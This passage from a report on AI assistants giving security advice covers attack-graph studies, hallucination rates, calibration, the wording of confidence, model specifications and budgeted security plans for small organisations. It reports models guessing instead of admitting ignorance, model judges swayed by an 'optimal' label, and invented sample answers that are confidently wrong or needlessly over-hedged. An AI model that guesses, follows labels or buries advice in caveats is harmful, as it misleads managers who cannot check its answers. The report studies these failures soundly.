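| Controls chosen | Thief's chance with a stolen password | Thief's chance with a lookalike invoice | Chance by the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
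| MFA (leaves 10%) and sign-in alerts (leave 20%) | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| MFA and phoning suppliers (leaves 30%) | 10% | 30% | 30% |

MFA and alerts are the two strongest individual controls, but using only those two leaves the second route unprotected. The better plan uses a weaker control that covers that route.

The researchers built seven graphs from documented types of attack, such as ransomware and theft of card data from shops. They gave four leading models the graphs, the controls and a budget, and compared the models' choices with the mathematical optimum. The models came close to the optimum on the four simplest problems but fell clearly short of it on the larger graphs.

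The models were less dependable when they had to judge someone else's plan. Malacaria and Zhang created a deliberately poor plan, and four models gave it an average of 1.76 on a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 6 ("excellent"). When the researchers labelled the same plan "optimal defender", its average rose to 3.44, and it scored higher than the truly optimal plan in 26% of comparisons. That share was 71% when the instructions instead asked for numerical scores and did not mention reducing risk.

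A small organisation could easily create this effect by accident. A manager might paste in a quotation from the IT provider and ask, "Is this recommended package good for us?" The word "recommended" may make the assistant's verdict more favourable, although the experiment did not test that word. As a precaution, it seems sensible to remove the supplier's praise and ask which attacks the package would not stop.

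The evaluators also needed to see the routes. When the researchers removed both the graph and the names of the controls, the models gave their highest marks to a plan to buy the strongest controls first, which is the mistake in the second row of the table. An assistant that doesn't know how the charity pays its bills lacks similar information.

The calculated optimum depends on assumptions about how effective each control is, and nobody knows the true figures. In one version of the test, the models preferred a plan built around encrypting card details from the moment a customer pays. That plan scored lower in the calculation, but security specialists widely regard this kind of encryption as a strong control. The models' preference may reflect a failure to use the problem as given, or relevant information that the graph left out.

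### Gaps in the evidence

Most questions in these tests come from individuals asking about a personal account, a phone or a suspicious message. The two decision-making studies are about organisations, but larger or more technical ones. None of the tests scores a plan for a charity with eight staff, two hours a month for security and an IT provider who holds the administrator password. An answer can be right on every point in these tests and still give such a charity 30 tasks, more than it has time for.

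The newer evidence also only partly covers the most common mistake in Prakash and colleagues' study. Meiklejohn and colleagues left out questions whose answers depended on a specific version of an app or operating system, because those answers go out of date quickly. This made sense for a test meant to last, but it removed some of the questions most likely to produce wrong menu steps. The 82% average may therefore overstate how well the models can guide someone through changing a setting.

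The advice tests also use single questions in English. In a real conversation, an assistant could ask what email service the charity uses, and the manager could reply that a menu item isn't there. These exchanges might correct some mistakes, but an early mistake might also affect the rest of the plan.

All the models in these studies are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which came out in the autumn of 2026. The newer models may well give better security advice, but *HelpBench* found only small changes between versions, which is a reason not to assume it.

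### How often the newest models guess

More recent figures cover a related problem, how models respond when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a factual recall test called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The questions cover many fields but do not ask for security advice.

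Guessing rates varied widely between models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis reported in November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time at its maximum effort setting. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, published in October, reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

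A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so its later scores are not comparable with these.

Suppose a manager asks two models the same 100 factual questions, and each can answer 60 correctly. The first guesses on 59% of the other 40, so it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 questions. More than a quarter of its answers are wrong. The second guesses on 4% of the 40 and gives about two wrong answers, or 3% of its total. This makes the second model far safer for somebody who cannot check the answers.

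These rates may not carry over to security questions, because advice is rarely a single fact and an assistant with web search can look facts up rather than rely on its training. The test most resembles the small, exact parts of a security answer, such as a menu name, a support address or this month's patching deadline. For those, a manager should ask the assistant for a link to the supplier's current help page, and should then open it.

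## How can an answer state doubt and still be usable?

When an assistant has no good basis for an answer, saying so is safer than guessing. For most security questions, though, it has decent grounds but could still be wrong. It has to tell the manager how far to trust the answer, in words that a busy person will understand correctly and still act on.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant marks 50 answers "90% sure" and 45 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 35 are correct, it is overconfident.

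Researchers often use the expected calibration error to measure how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving bigger groups more weight. A low error is good, but an assistant that achieves one can still have a serious weakness. In an invented example, four assistants answer the same 100 questions and each gets 75 right.

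| Assistant | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 95% on 60 answers (57 right), 45% on 40 answers (18 right) | 0 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 75% on every answer | 0 | 0.19 |
| Overconfident | 95% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Noncommittal | 50% on every answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The uniform assistant is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same 75% confidence, so a manager can't use that figure to decide which answers to check. A manager who checked 40 answers at random would find about 10 of the 25 mistakes. With the discerning assistant, the manager could check the 40 low-confidence answers and find 22 mistakes.

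The Brier score captures this difference. For a single answer it is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability that the answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. An assistant that says "90%" scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, while one that says "50%" scores 0.25 either way. The score for a set of answers is the average.

Overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. If the assistant states a probability p that its answer is right, and the real probability is q, the expected score is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², where lower is better. This simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the assistant gets the best expected score by stating p = q.

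The Brier score only works when somebody can set y, which records whether a claim is correct. "Cyber Essentials allows 14 days for serious fixes" is either right or wrong on a given date, but "A phishing-simulation service is worth the money" has no agreed y because informed experts disagree about it.

### What a "may" can hide

If an assistant writes "you may need to install updates within 14 days", the manager can't tell why it is unsure. The assistant might have recalled the figure incorrectly, experts might disagree about whether the deadline makes sense for a small office, or the figure might be out of date. The manager would need to respond differently in each case.

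| Reason for doubt | Example | Clearer wording | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model isn't sure of a settled fact | Whether Google Workspace deletes unused accounts automatically | "Google's help page answers this. Check it before you rely on automatic deletion." | Open the page |
| Experts disagree | Whether to pay for simulated phishing | "Specialists disagree, and the best trial found a small benefit. With £500 a year, leave it out." | Follow the suggestion or decide otherwise; more searching won't settle it |
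| The advice may be out of date | The deadline for serious fixes | "Cyber Essentials allowed 14 days in early December 2026. Look up the current figure." | Check the date |

Replacing "may" with a percentage could still mislead a manager. If an answer gives a 99% probability that experts disagree about simulated phishing, the manager could take the number as a reason to buy the service.

Out-of-date advice is the hardest of these for a model to detect by itself. Years of web pages recommend changing passwords every 90 days, so a model trained on them could state this outdated rule with high confidence. An assistant therefore needs to check any advice that goes out of date quickly against a source that shows its date, however confident the model is.

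### How readers take an assistant's confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the person reading its answers. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Some were multiple-choice exam questions and others were trivia. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also extracted the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which participants never saw.

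In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers measured how often participants gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The rate was 59% to 60% for participants, compared with 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities. The explanations conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

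Participants also trusted the multiple-choice answers far too much, probably partly because of how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They drew them from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and participants may have been used to higher accuracy. This problem doesn't affect the result about telling right answers from wrong ones.

The second experiment, with another 179 people, changed the wording of the models' explanations. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose with each step. Across all the models, people also trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at spotting the mistakes in them. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The effect of length is worrying for security advice, because GPT-4's answers in the study by Prakash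 and colleagues were much longer than that.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an honest assistant by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates became more accurate for all three models, but they didn't choose more correct answers on the multiple-choice questions, because they could see which answers were doubtful but had no better ones to replace them. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

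If an assistant says it isn't sure whether Google deletes unused accounts, a charity manager can't work out the answer from general knowledge. Stating the doubt is useful only if the assistant also gives the manager a page to check or a person to ask.

The exact phrase matters as well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often readers relied on an answer after different openings.

| Opening | Readers who relied on the answer |
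|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Readers relied on "pretty sure" 52% of the time and "pretty confident" 84% of the time, though most writers would treat the two phrases as the same. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 readers for each phrase. Small differences therefore mean little, since the gap between 52% and 68% would be four people. But the drop to 4% for "I'm not sure" is far too big to be chance, and that was the hedge chat models in the study produced most often.

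*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that numbers express confidence more precisely than words, but that people can find them hard to interpret and act on. Words feel more natural, though people differ a lot in what they think "very confident" means.

A newer experiment found a much weaker effect, on a different measure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with an AI system's advice and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They averaged about 5.9 when the system's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low, so they evidently noticed the low certainty but were only slightly less confident in their own decisions. Explaining the system's uncertainty to them made no difference to their confidence. When the advice was wrong, they still averaged 5.6 to 5.8.

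Experience can correct misplaced trust if people see the results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of a model's answers depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the model's stated confidence. A charity rarely finds out whether its security advice was accurate, so how an answer words its confidence probably matters more there than it did in the laboratory.

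### Do caveats make people do nothing?

A trustee who reads several caveats might close the chat and change nothing. That could easily be worse than following slightly imperfect advice, especially if the advice was to turn on MFA.

There is some evidence for this worry. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an earlier study in which hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without making them more accurate. The 4% figure for "I'm not sure" is consistent with this. But rejecting an answer in an experiment is different from abandoning a task. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had to respond to every question, so we can't tell from their results how many would have given up.

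The worry is most justified when a caveat covers the whole answer. Suppose an assistant gives the charity five pieces of advice. It is 95% sure of four and 50% sure of the fifth, the location of a menu. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁴ × 0.5, or about 41%. An assistant that honestly described its confidence in the whole answer would sound doubtful, and the manager might then distrust the advice about MFA because the assistant was unsure where a menu was.

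It makes sense for the assistant to attach its doubt to the menu and state the rest firmly, because the manager then knows what to do today and which detail to check. The arithmetic supports this, but an experiment on where to put doubt gives some reason for caution.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking doubt on single words, on the relations an answer asserts, and on the answer as a whole. Marking single words made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect errors. Marking relations made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the marking as a substitute for checking. Marking the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, which fits the objection to blanket caveats.

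These results may not apply directly to a recommendation such as "turn on MFA", which is longer than a word and more practical than a relation between facts. But they do suggest that an answer should say what to do about an uncertain item as well as flag it, for example "search your provider's help pages for two-step verification". This gives the reader a reason to leave the chat and look, which coloured highlighting doesn't.

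Links to sources probably help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations alone made people rely more on answers, right or wrong, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that citations can raise trust even when the source barely supports the claim. An assistant should therefore link only to the page that states the rule.

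A doubt belongs in the answer if it could change what the manager does. Some doubts can be left out because they couldn't. For example, nobody knows exactly how much MFA reduces a small charity's total incidents, and estimates vary enormously between kinds of organisation and outcome. But every plausible figure supports turning it on for email, so a paragraph about the uncertainty would only distract the manager.

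### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, and that the Model Spec is organised around five values.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency as one of OpenAI's values for its models, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An answer full of caveats could be truthful about uncertainty and still fail on agency, because the manager would be no better able to choose.

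The rules also allow a direct answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked, should otherwise approach questions objectively, and shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A manager who asks "should we buy a VPN?" is asking for a verdict, even if the trustees have already said they want a VPN.

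The decision remains the charity's. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which the model can point out consequences a person has overlooked, but must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their decision. An assistant can call the VPN a poor use of £500 and still help the charity choose one.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. Two examples in the previous version are closer to the charity's problem. In the first, a user asks "should I buy Acme stock?", and OpenAI (2025) marks a reply as a violation because it offers only a disclaimer and a list of general factors to consider. In the second, a user asks why they get dizzy on standing up, and OpenAI marks "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. The approved reply gives the likely explanation,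 suggests standing up slowly and describes when to see a doctor.

That medical reply is a good model for security advice because it gives a likely answer, a safe first step and guidance on when to get help. The 2026 version has replaced the document that reply came from, although Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

When Anthropic announced its equivalent document for Claude, which it calls a constitution, it wrote that it wants Claude to hold "high standards of honesty" and to bring "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity" to real decisions. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Honesty rules out pretending to know, but deciding how many caveats a busy trustee can use takes judgement.

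Written rules are also only evidence of what a company wants. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, published on OpenAI's own blog, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, using a version of the Spec from before the October update. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how people use the models. Constantin reports that when OpenAI published the October update, it admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

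### Three answers to one question

Suppose the manager of the eight-person charity asks, "Should we change passwords every 90 days and buy a VPN?" A confident bad answer might read:

> Yes to both. Changing passwords every 90 days locks out anyone who has stolen one, and a VPN encrypts your connection so hackers can't get into your accounts. Set a quarterly reminder and choose a reputable VPN for all eight staff.

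This advice is very easy to follow, which makes it more harmful, and nothing in its wording would lead the manager to check it. It includes the password expiry rule that NIST has dropped and the false claim that the VPN stops account takeover. The charity would have to change passwords 32 times a year for its email accounts alone. If the VPN cost £4 a month per person, it would use £384 of the £500 budget.

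An over-hedged answer might read:

> Some experts recommend regular password changes, while others say these may be less effective than once thought. A VPN may improve security in some situations but may not suit every organisation. Guidance can change, so you may wish to consult a qualified cybersecurity professional before deciding.

Nothing in this answer is clearly false, but the manager still doesn't know what to do. "Some experts" and "others" make the password question sound evenly balanced, when research and official standards now mostly support one side. The mention of "many factors" doesn't help because the answer names none of them. The advice to consult a professional doesn't account for the charity's budget, and the manager probably asked an assistant because there was no professional to ask.

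The Brier score penalises this kind of answer too. Suppose the model assigns a well-calibrated 95% probability to the claim that NIST's standard forbids routine password changes. Stating 95% would give an expected score of about 0.05. If the wording leads the manager to understand 50% instead, the expected score for that conveyed probability is 0.25, about five times worse.

A good answer might read:

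> You don't need scheduled password changes or a VPN. You can keep a password until there is a sign that someone else has it, but then you need to change it the same day. The time you save is better spent turning on multi-factor authentication (a second check at sign-in) for all eight email accounts. Menus move, but you can look for the setting by searching your email provider's help pages for "two-step verification". The evidence against scheduled password changes is strong. People who have to change a password often make a small change that an attacker can guess, and since 2025 the American standards body NIST has told services not to force scheduled changes. If a funder requires them, you could ask whether it accepts NIST's rule. If it doesn't, you'll need to follow the funder's rule, and a password manager can create each new password. A VPN hides your traffic from the network you are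 using, but it can't stop someone typing a password into a fake sign-in page. This advice is based on how VPNs work, not on a trial in small charities, and was current in December 2026. It may change if staff need to reach files on a computer in your office, or if anyone travels with very sensitive files.

The verdict comes first because the manager asked a yes-or-no question and might not read to the end. Even a manager who reads only the first paragraph will turn on MFA. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, the explanations that expressed doubt began with it, and readers' trust fell. This answer opens with the part that deserves confidence and states each doubt next to the detail it concerns.

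Each recommendation has a short reason, which the manager can reuse if a salesperson later claims that another VPN prevents phishing. A longer explanation would probably make the answer more persuasive without making its mistakes easier to spot.

The answer describes the evidence for passwords and VPNs separately because it differs in strength. It states the kind of evidence instead of a percentage. A manager can understand "not from a trial in small charities", but "85% confident" would not show whether the doubt was about the model's memory, the experts or the age of the advice.

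The dates help when sources conflict. A manager who finds the German guidance from 2019 can see that the NIST rule is newer. The December 2026 date also shows when the VPN advice was current, so somebody who finds the answer in the charity's files two years later knows to recheck it.

The last sentences about passwords and VPNs give the circumstances that would change the advice, such as a funder's requirement, a computer in the office or a trip. The manager can recognise these without any expertise. Most of the assistant's real uncertainty is about how the charity works, and these sentences address it. The over-hedged answer mentioned only "many factors" and left the manager to work out what they were.

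It's debatable whether the answer should have mentioned the 2026 attacks on hotel Wi-Fi, which could be what prompted the question about VPNs. Mentioning them would help a charity whose staff travel often but distract one whose staff work from the same office every day. If the manager had mentioned hotels, the assistant should have warned about fake sign-in pages there.

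## What should the answer recommend first when time and money are short?

"How do we protect ourselves?" is harder to answer well than a question about two specific topics, such as passwords and VPNs, because an assistant could recommend hundreds of measures and most of them would do some good.

### 374 recommendations

In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) identified 374 different recommendations for ordinary users in 1,264 web documents about online security, most of them found through Google in 2017. The US government alone gave 205 of these recommendations.

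The researchers then asked 41 security professionals to judge the recommendations. The experts considered 89% of them effective and placed 118 among the "top 5" things a user should do. Members of the public placed 146 in their top three, and their priorities had little or no correlation with the experts'.

The figure of 118 probably exaggerates the disagreement. Three experts rated each recommendation, and each expert saw about 38 on average, so nobody had to pick five from the full list. There was also some agreement on the top priorities. Updating the system and using unique passwords were both in these experts' top three, as they were for experts in two earlier studies. Those studies and a 2019 replication also found that experts and non-experts consider different practices most important.

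But some individual ratings are hard to defend. The experts' median estimates were that turning off Bluetooth reduces a typical user's risk by 40% and encrypting a hard drive reduces it by 5%. Every expert who rated the advice to change a password only after it is compromised called it harmful, although NIST had already changed its position. Polling experts about one tip at a time is therefore a poor way to decide what an assistant should recommend first.

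### The effort budget

People and organisations will spend only so much time and effort on security. Redmiles and colleagues call this limit a "compliance budget", a term from earlier research. Every rule uses some of it, even a rule that achieves nothing. For this reason, *Echoes in the Digital Abyss* (2026) suggests keeping guidance minimal. When people reach their limit, they don't necessarily drop the least important task.

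Suppose an assistant gives the charity's manager 30 tasks, four of which matter far more than the rest, and the manager does eight. If the manager chose at random, the chance of doing all four would be about 1 in 400 (8 × 7 × 6 × 5 divided by 30 × 29 × 28 × 27). If the assistant listed only eight tasks, including those four, a manager who did eight would be certain to do them all. Real managers don't choose at random, but the weak correlation between public and expert priorities suggests that they don't choose very well either. *Cybersecurity Guidance for Smart Homes* (2026) finds that online advice still often leaves users to work out what is credible and relevant.

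### What official programmes put first

The NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit, a free website for sole traders and small organisations, opened to the public in October 2025. It divides the work into three layers, starting with "Foundation", which includes securing email accounts and devices and using a password manager. Next is "Improver", which includes removing unnecessary accounts and checking antivirus software, followed by "Enhanced". techUK's *New NCSC toolkit helps small businesses take first steps* (2025) describes this order as favouring high-impact, low-effort actions.

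The NCSC's *Motivating small organisations to take action* explains that small organisations had been skim-reading its older guidance and wrongly assuming they had already followed it. In an early trial, the NCSC gave each of 67 businesses with fewer than ten staff one of three versions of its advice and two weeks to follow it. The new versions had about 17 steps.

| Version | Average steps completed |
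|---|---|
| The existing Small Business Guide | 1.38 |
| New step-by-step guidance, as a web article | 1.48 |
| Step-by-step guidance in the toolkit, with progress tracking and rewards | 4.00 |

This is discouraging for AI assistants, because a chatbot's numbered list looks more like the web article than the toolkit. The trial was small, paid its participants and relied on self-reports. Still, an assistant could reasonably offer one step at a time and invite the manager to come back after each one.

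In a later trial without payment, users who completed at least one step completed an average of 7.9 out of about 30. The NCSC also had a professional adviser check the work of six very small businesses, and 93% of the 133 steps they marked as done were technically correct. This suggests that people without expertise can follow well-written instructions. None of these trials counted security incidents. The NCSC assumes that each correctly completed step makes an organisation more resilient.

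Cyber Essentials is a certificate, so an organisation either passes or fails. It covers firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* says that many people suggested further controls, but that each one would have made the scheme harder and more expensive.

The five controls have no official order, but the marking rules imply one. IASME runs the scheme for the NCSC, and its *Important Update* (2026) announced stricter marking for assessments opened after 26 April 2026. An organisation now fails automatically if it doesn't use MFA on a cloud service where MFA is available, even at extra cost, or if it takes more than 14 days to install critical or high-risk updates.

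The NCSC's current *Cyber Essentials* rules (2026) strongly recommend backups but don't require them, and don't mention checking a supplier's bank details. They also cover personal devices that volunteers and trustees use for the organisation's data. If five trustees each read the charity's email on their own laptop and phone, the manager has ten more devices to check. By contrast, the NCSC's *Top tips for staying secure online* (2024), a poster for individuals, has only five tips, including backups.

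Small firms in the United States can get security advice from several federal agencies. Redmiles and colleagues proposed a single authority for this advice, like the surgeon general for health, because the government's 205 recommendations had no common order of priority. Indiana University's list for local governments does rank controls, but by how much sources agree on them rather than by how well they work.

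### Do certified organisations have fewer incidents?

Cyber Essentials has better outcome evidence than the toolkit, though official claims overstate it. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) repeats an NCSC figure that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, gives a newer figure of 92%, which came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. The government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page also uses the 92% figure and adds that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats".

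Certified organisations are unusual, so the comparison is unreliable. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. According to DSIT, certified organisations thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. About a third had first certified mainly because government contracts required it.

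The insurance may also distort the figures. British organisations with a turnover under £20 million get £25,000 of cover when they certify the whole organisation, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*. Some may forget they have the policy, while firms that bought the same cover separately may have been expecting trouble. Either would make certified organisations claim less often than the others, even if the controls did nothing. Anne W doesn't give the number of claims or say whether the insurer adjusted for differences between the firms.

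The NCSC also cites a wealth manager that saw about 80% fewer incidents after asking its 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, the version with an independent technical test. There was no comparison group, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop was due to the certification.

Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, reconstructed 45 real breaches from a security company's reports. They judged that the five Cyber Essentials controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the start. Once attackers got further in, the victims also needed measures such as backups, staff awareness and monitoring. This judgement was made after the event, but it supports using the controls and suggests that a small organisation should add backups.

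The controls also have a limited purpose, which doesn't include stopping fake invoices. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, an earlier evaluation, explains that their designers had in mind remote attacks that use widely available tools to exploit vulnerabilities.

### How to choose the steps

An assistant can take the agreed basics from these programmes and fit them to the organisation:

1. Name the harms that are both fairly likely and expensive. For the charity, these are email takeover, payment fraud and losing the donor database.
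2. List what the organisation already has, and who can change it. The charity may have MFA on three accounts out of eight, or an IT provider who controls all of them.
3. Choose free settings that need no upkeep.
4. Add one habit, for payments.
5. Stop.

Upkeep matters because the charity bears its cost every year. Suppose the manager's and bookkeeper's time is worth £15 an hour and a successful fraud would cost the charity £3,000. A measure pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of that fraud by at least its yearly cost divided by £3,000. The table spreads the cost of one-off work over five years.

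| Measure | Cost per year | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Phoning suppliers (half an hour to set up, then 15 two-minute calls a year) | £9 | 0.3 percentage points |
| MFA (four hours, once) | £12 | 0.4 percentage points |
| Changing eight passwords every quarter (five minutes each) | £40 | 1.3 percentage points |
| A VPN for eight staff | £384 | 12.8 percentage points |

Only about 3% of British charities report any bad outcome from a breach or attack in a year. At these prices, a VPN would cost a typical charity more than it saved, even if it prevented every one of those outcomes. Phoning suppliers is worth doing even if it prevents very little fraud. A much larger possible loss would change this calculation, which is one reason to include backups.

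The hardest part for an assistant is probably to stop adding tips, because there is always another that would help a little, and a longer answer looks more thorough. But a long list could keep the manager from getting past the first task.

### A year's plan for the charity

The manager has 24 hours and £500 for the year. The hours below are rough estimates for someone who isn't technical, and the backup price is based on an assumed service charge of £10 a month.

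| When | Step | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | List the accounts, the devices and who administers them, on one page | 0.5 | £0 |
| Month 1 | Agree with the bookkeeper and trustees to phone a known number before changing any supplier's bank details | 0.5 | £0 |
| Month 1 | Turn on MFA for the bookkeeper's email and all administrator accounts | 1 | £0 |
| Months 2–3 | Turn on MFA for everyone else's email, the bank and the donor database | 3 | £0 |
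| Month 3 | Delete the departed volunteer's login and any others that nobody uses | 1 | £0 |
| Months 4–5 | Turn on automatic updates for laptops, phones, browsers, website plug-ins and the router | 3 | £0 |
| Months 5–7 | Set up a separate backup of the donor database and shared files, and restore one file from it | 4 | £120 |
| Months 8–12 | Check three times for old logins, failed updates and a backup that won't restore | 3 | £0 |
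| Total | | 16 | £120 |

The plan for the first month covers the accounts and payments where an attack could harm the charity most. If the IT provider administers the email, the manager can ask it to require MFA for all eight staff and to confirm in writing when that is done.

While setting up MFA, each person can also choose a unique email password and save it in the browser, which the NCSC's poster accepts as an alternative to a password manager. The browser is a good place to start because the public rated "use a password manager" among the least practical recommendations in the study by Redmiles and colleagues.

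Under this timetable, a charity starting in January might not have a tested backup until July, so a manager who can find two free days in January should do the first 13 hours of work then and use the later months only for checks.

That leaves eight hours and £380. The answer should leave these unassigned because the charity will need time for new staff and lost phones, and money towards replacing a laptop that no longer gets updates.

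Several common recommendations don't make the list:

| Left out | Why | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| A VPN for all staff | Takes most of the budget and doesn't stop fake sign-in pages | Staff need to reach files on an office computer |
| Simulated phishing | Small benefit in the best trial | Someone else pays, and staff use it to practise reporting |
| Paid antivirus software | Most modern laptops include protection, which only needs to be on | A device has none built in |
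| A long written policy | Takes hours to write and changes no settings | A funder or insurer asks for one |
| Cyber Essentials certification | Costs too much in the first year | A contract or funder requires it |
| Settings against forged email | Mainly protect people who receive messages in the charity's name, and need technical changes | The IT provider can make the changes |

Certification makes more sense in the second year, when most of the work is done, though this is the closest of these decisions. usecure's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Essentials Plus Explained*, a vendor's guide, gives a 2026 price of roughly £320 plus VAT for up to nine employees. That is £384, which would bring the year's spending to £504. The certificate comes with insurance and a 24-hour incident helpline, which could both be useful to a charity with nobody to call. But the manager would also have to bring the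 trustees' devices up to standard, which would probably take more than the eight hours left.

The settings that protect against forged email take very little of the manager's time. The NCSC has a free online tool that checks an organisation's email domain in seconds, and the manager can forward the result to the IT provider.

### A clinic with patient records

A clinic's most serious risks are losing access to its patient records and having them stolen. The payment rule stays in the first month because it takes only half an hour, but the first accounts to get MFA should include those of everyone who can open the records. Backups move up to the second month. If a supplier hosts the records, the clinic should ask how often it backs them up and how long a full restoration would take. Staff also need a way to see patients while the records are unavailable, such as a printed list of the day's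 appointments.

The clinic should also encrypt its laptops. The experts estimated that this reduces risk by 5% for a typical user, but a laptop stolen from a clinic could expose hundreds of patients. If reception staff share one login, each person needs their own, with access only to what the job requires. All this will probably take more than 24 hours, so a clinic should expect to pay for some help.

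### A shop with its own server

A shop whose server accepts connections from the internet should deal with the server first, because attackers can find it automatically. The NCSC rules are a good checklist for the first session. The shop, or whoever maintains its server, should replace default passwords, block incoming connections that it doesn't need, and remove software that no longer gets updates. It should also block access to the firewall's administration page from the internet. If the shop really needs to keep that page open, the rules require MFA or a short list of permitted addresses.

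Updates are harder, because the NCSC reportedly now expects serious fixes on internet-facing systems within hours. Nobody with only two hours a month can meet that deadline by hand. The shop may do best to replace its server with a ready-made online service for sales or files. The provider then typically handles the firewall, updates and malware protection, while the shop still controls who can sign in and shares responsibility for the settings. If the shop rented a virtual server instead, it would still be partly responsible for updates.

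If the shop has to keep its server, most of the £500 should go to someone who will maintain it. MFA on email and the phone call before changing a supplier's bank details come next. Everything else on the charity's list can wait.

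## When should an assistant ask, refer or decline?

The plans for the charity, the clinic and the shop all assume that nobody has broken in and that nobody with access to the accounts wants to harm the organisation. If either assumption is wrong, advice that is normally good can make things worse.

### When standard advice does harm

Suppose the charity's bookkeeper has already typed a password into a fake sign-in page. Advice to change the password is correct but incomplete, because the attacker may still be signed in or may have set the mailbox to forward copies of every message. If the laptop is infected, the attacker may see the new password too, so the bookkeeper should change it from another device. With ransomware, someone who plugs in the backup drive to rescue files can lose the backup too. The usual first step is to disconnect the affected computers from the network without wiping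 them, because wiping destroys evidence a specialist would need.

Suppose the manager suspects the bookkeeper of diverting payments. Restricting access straight away would warn the bookkeeper, who might still be an administrator and could delete emails that would prove the theft. The manager should first copy the records and tell the chair of trustees. But if money is still leaving, the manager should call the bank at once, even if the bookkeeper notices.

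When somebody is targeting a campaign group, a suspicious email sent to the group is evidence, and a specialist may be able to use it to work out who else received one. Most other offices can just delete such an email.

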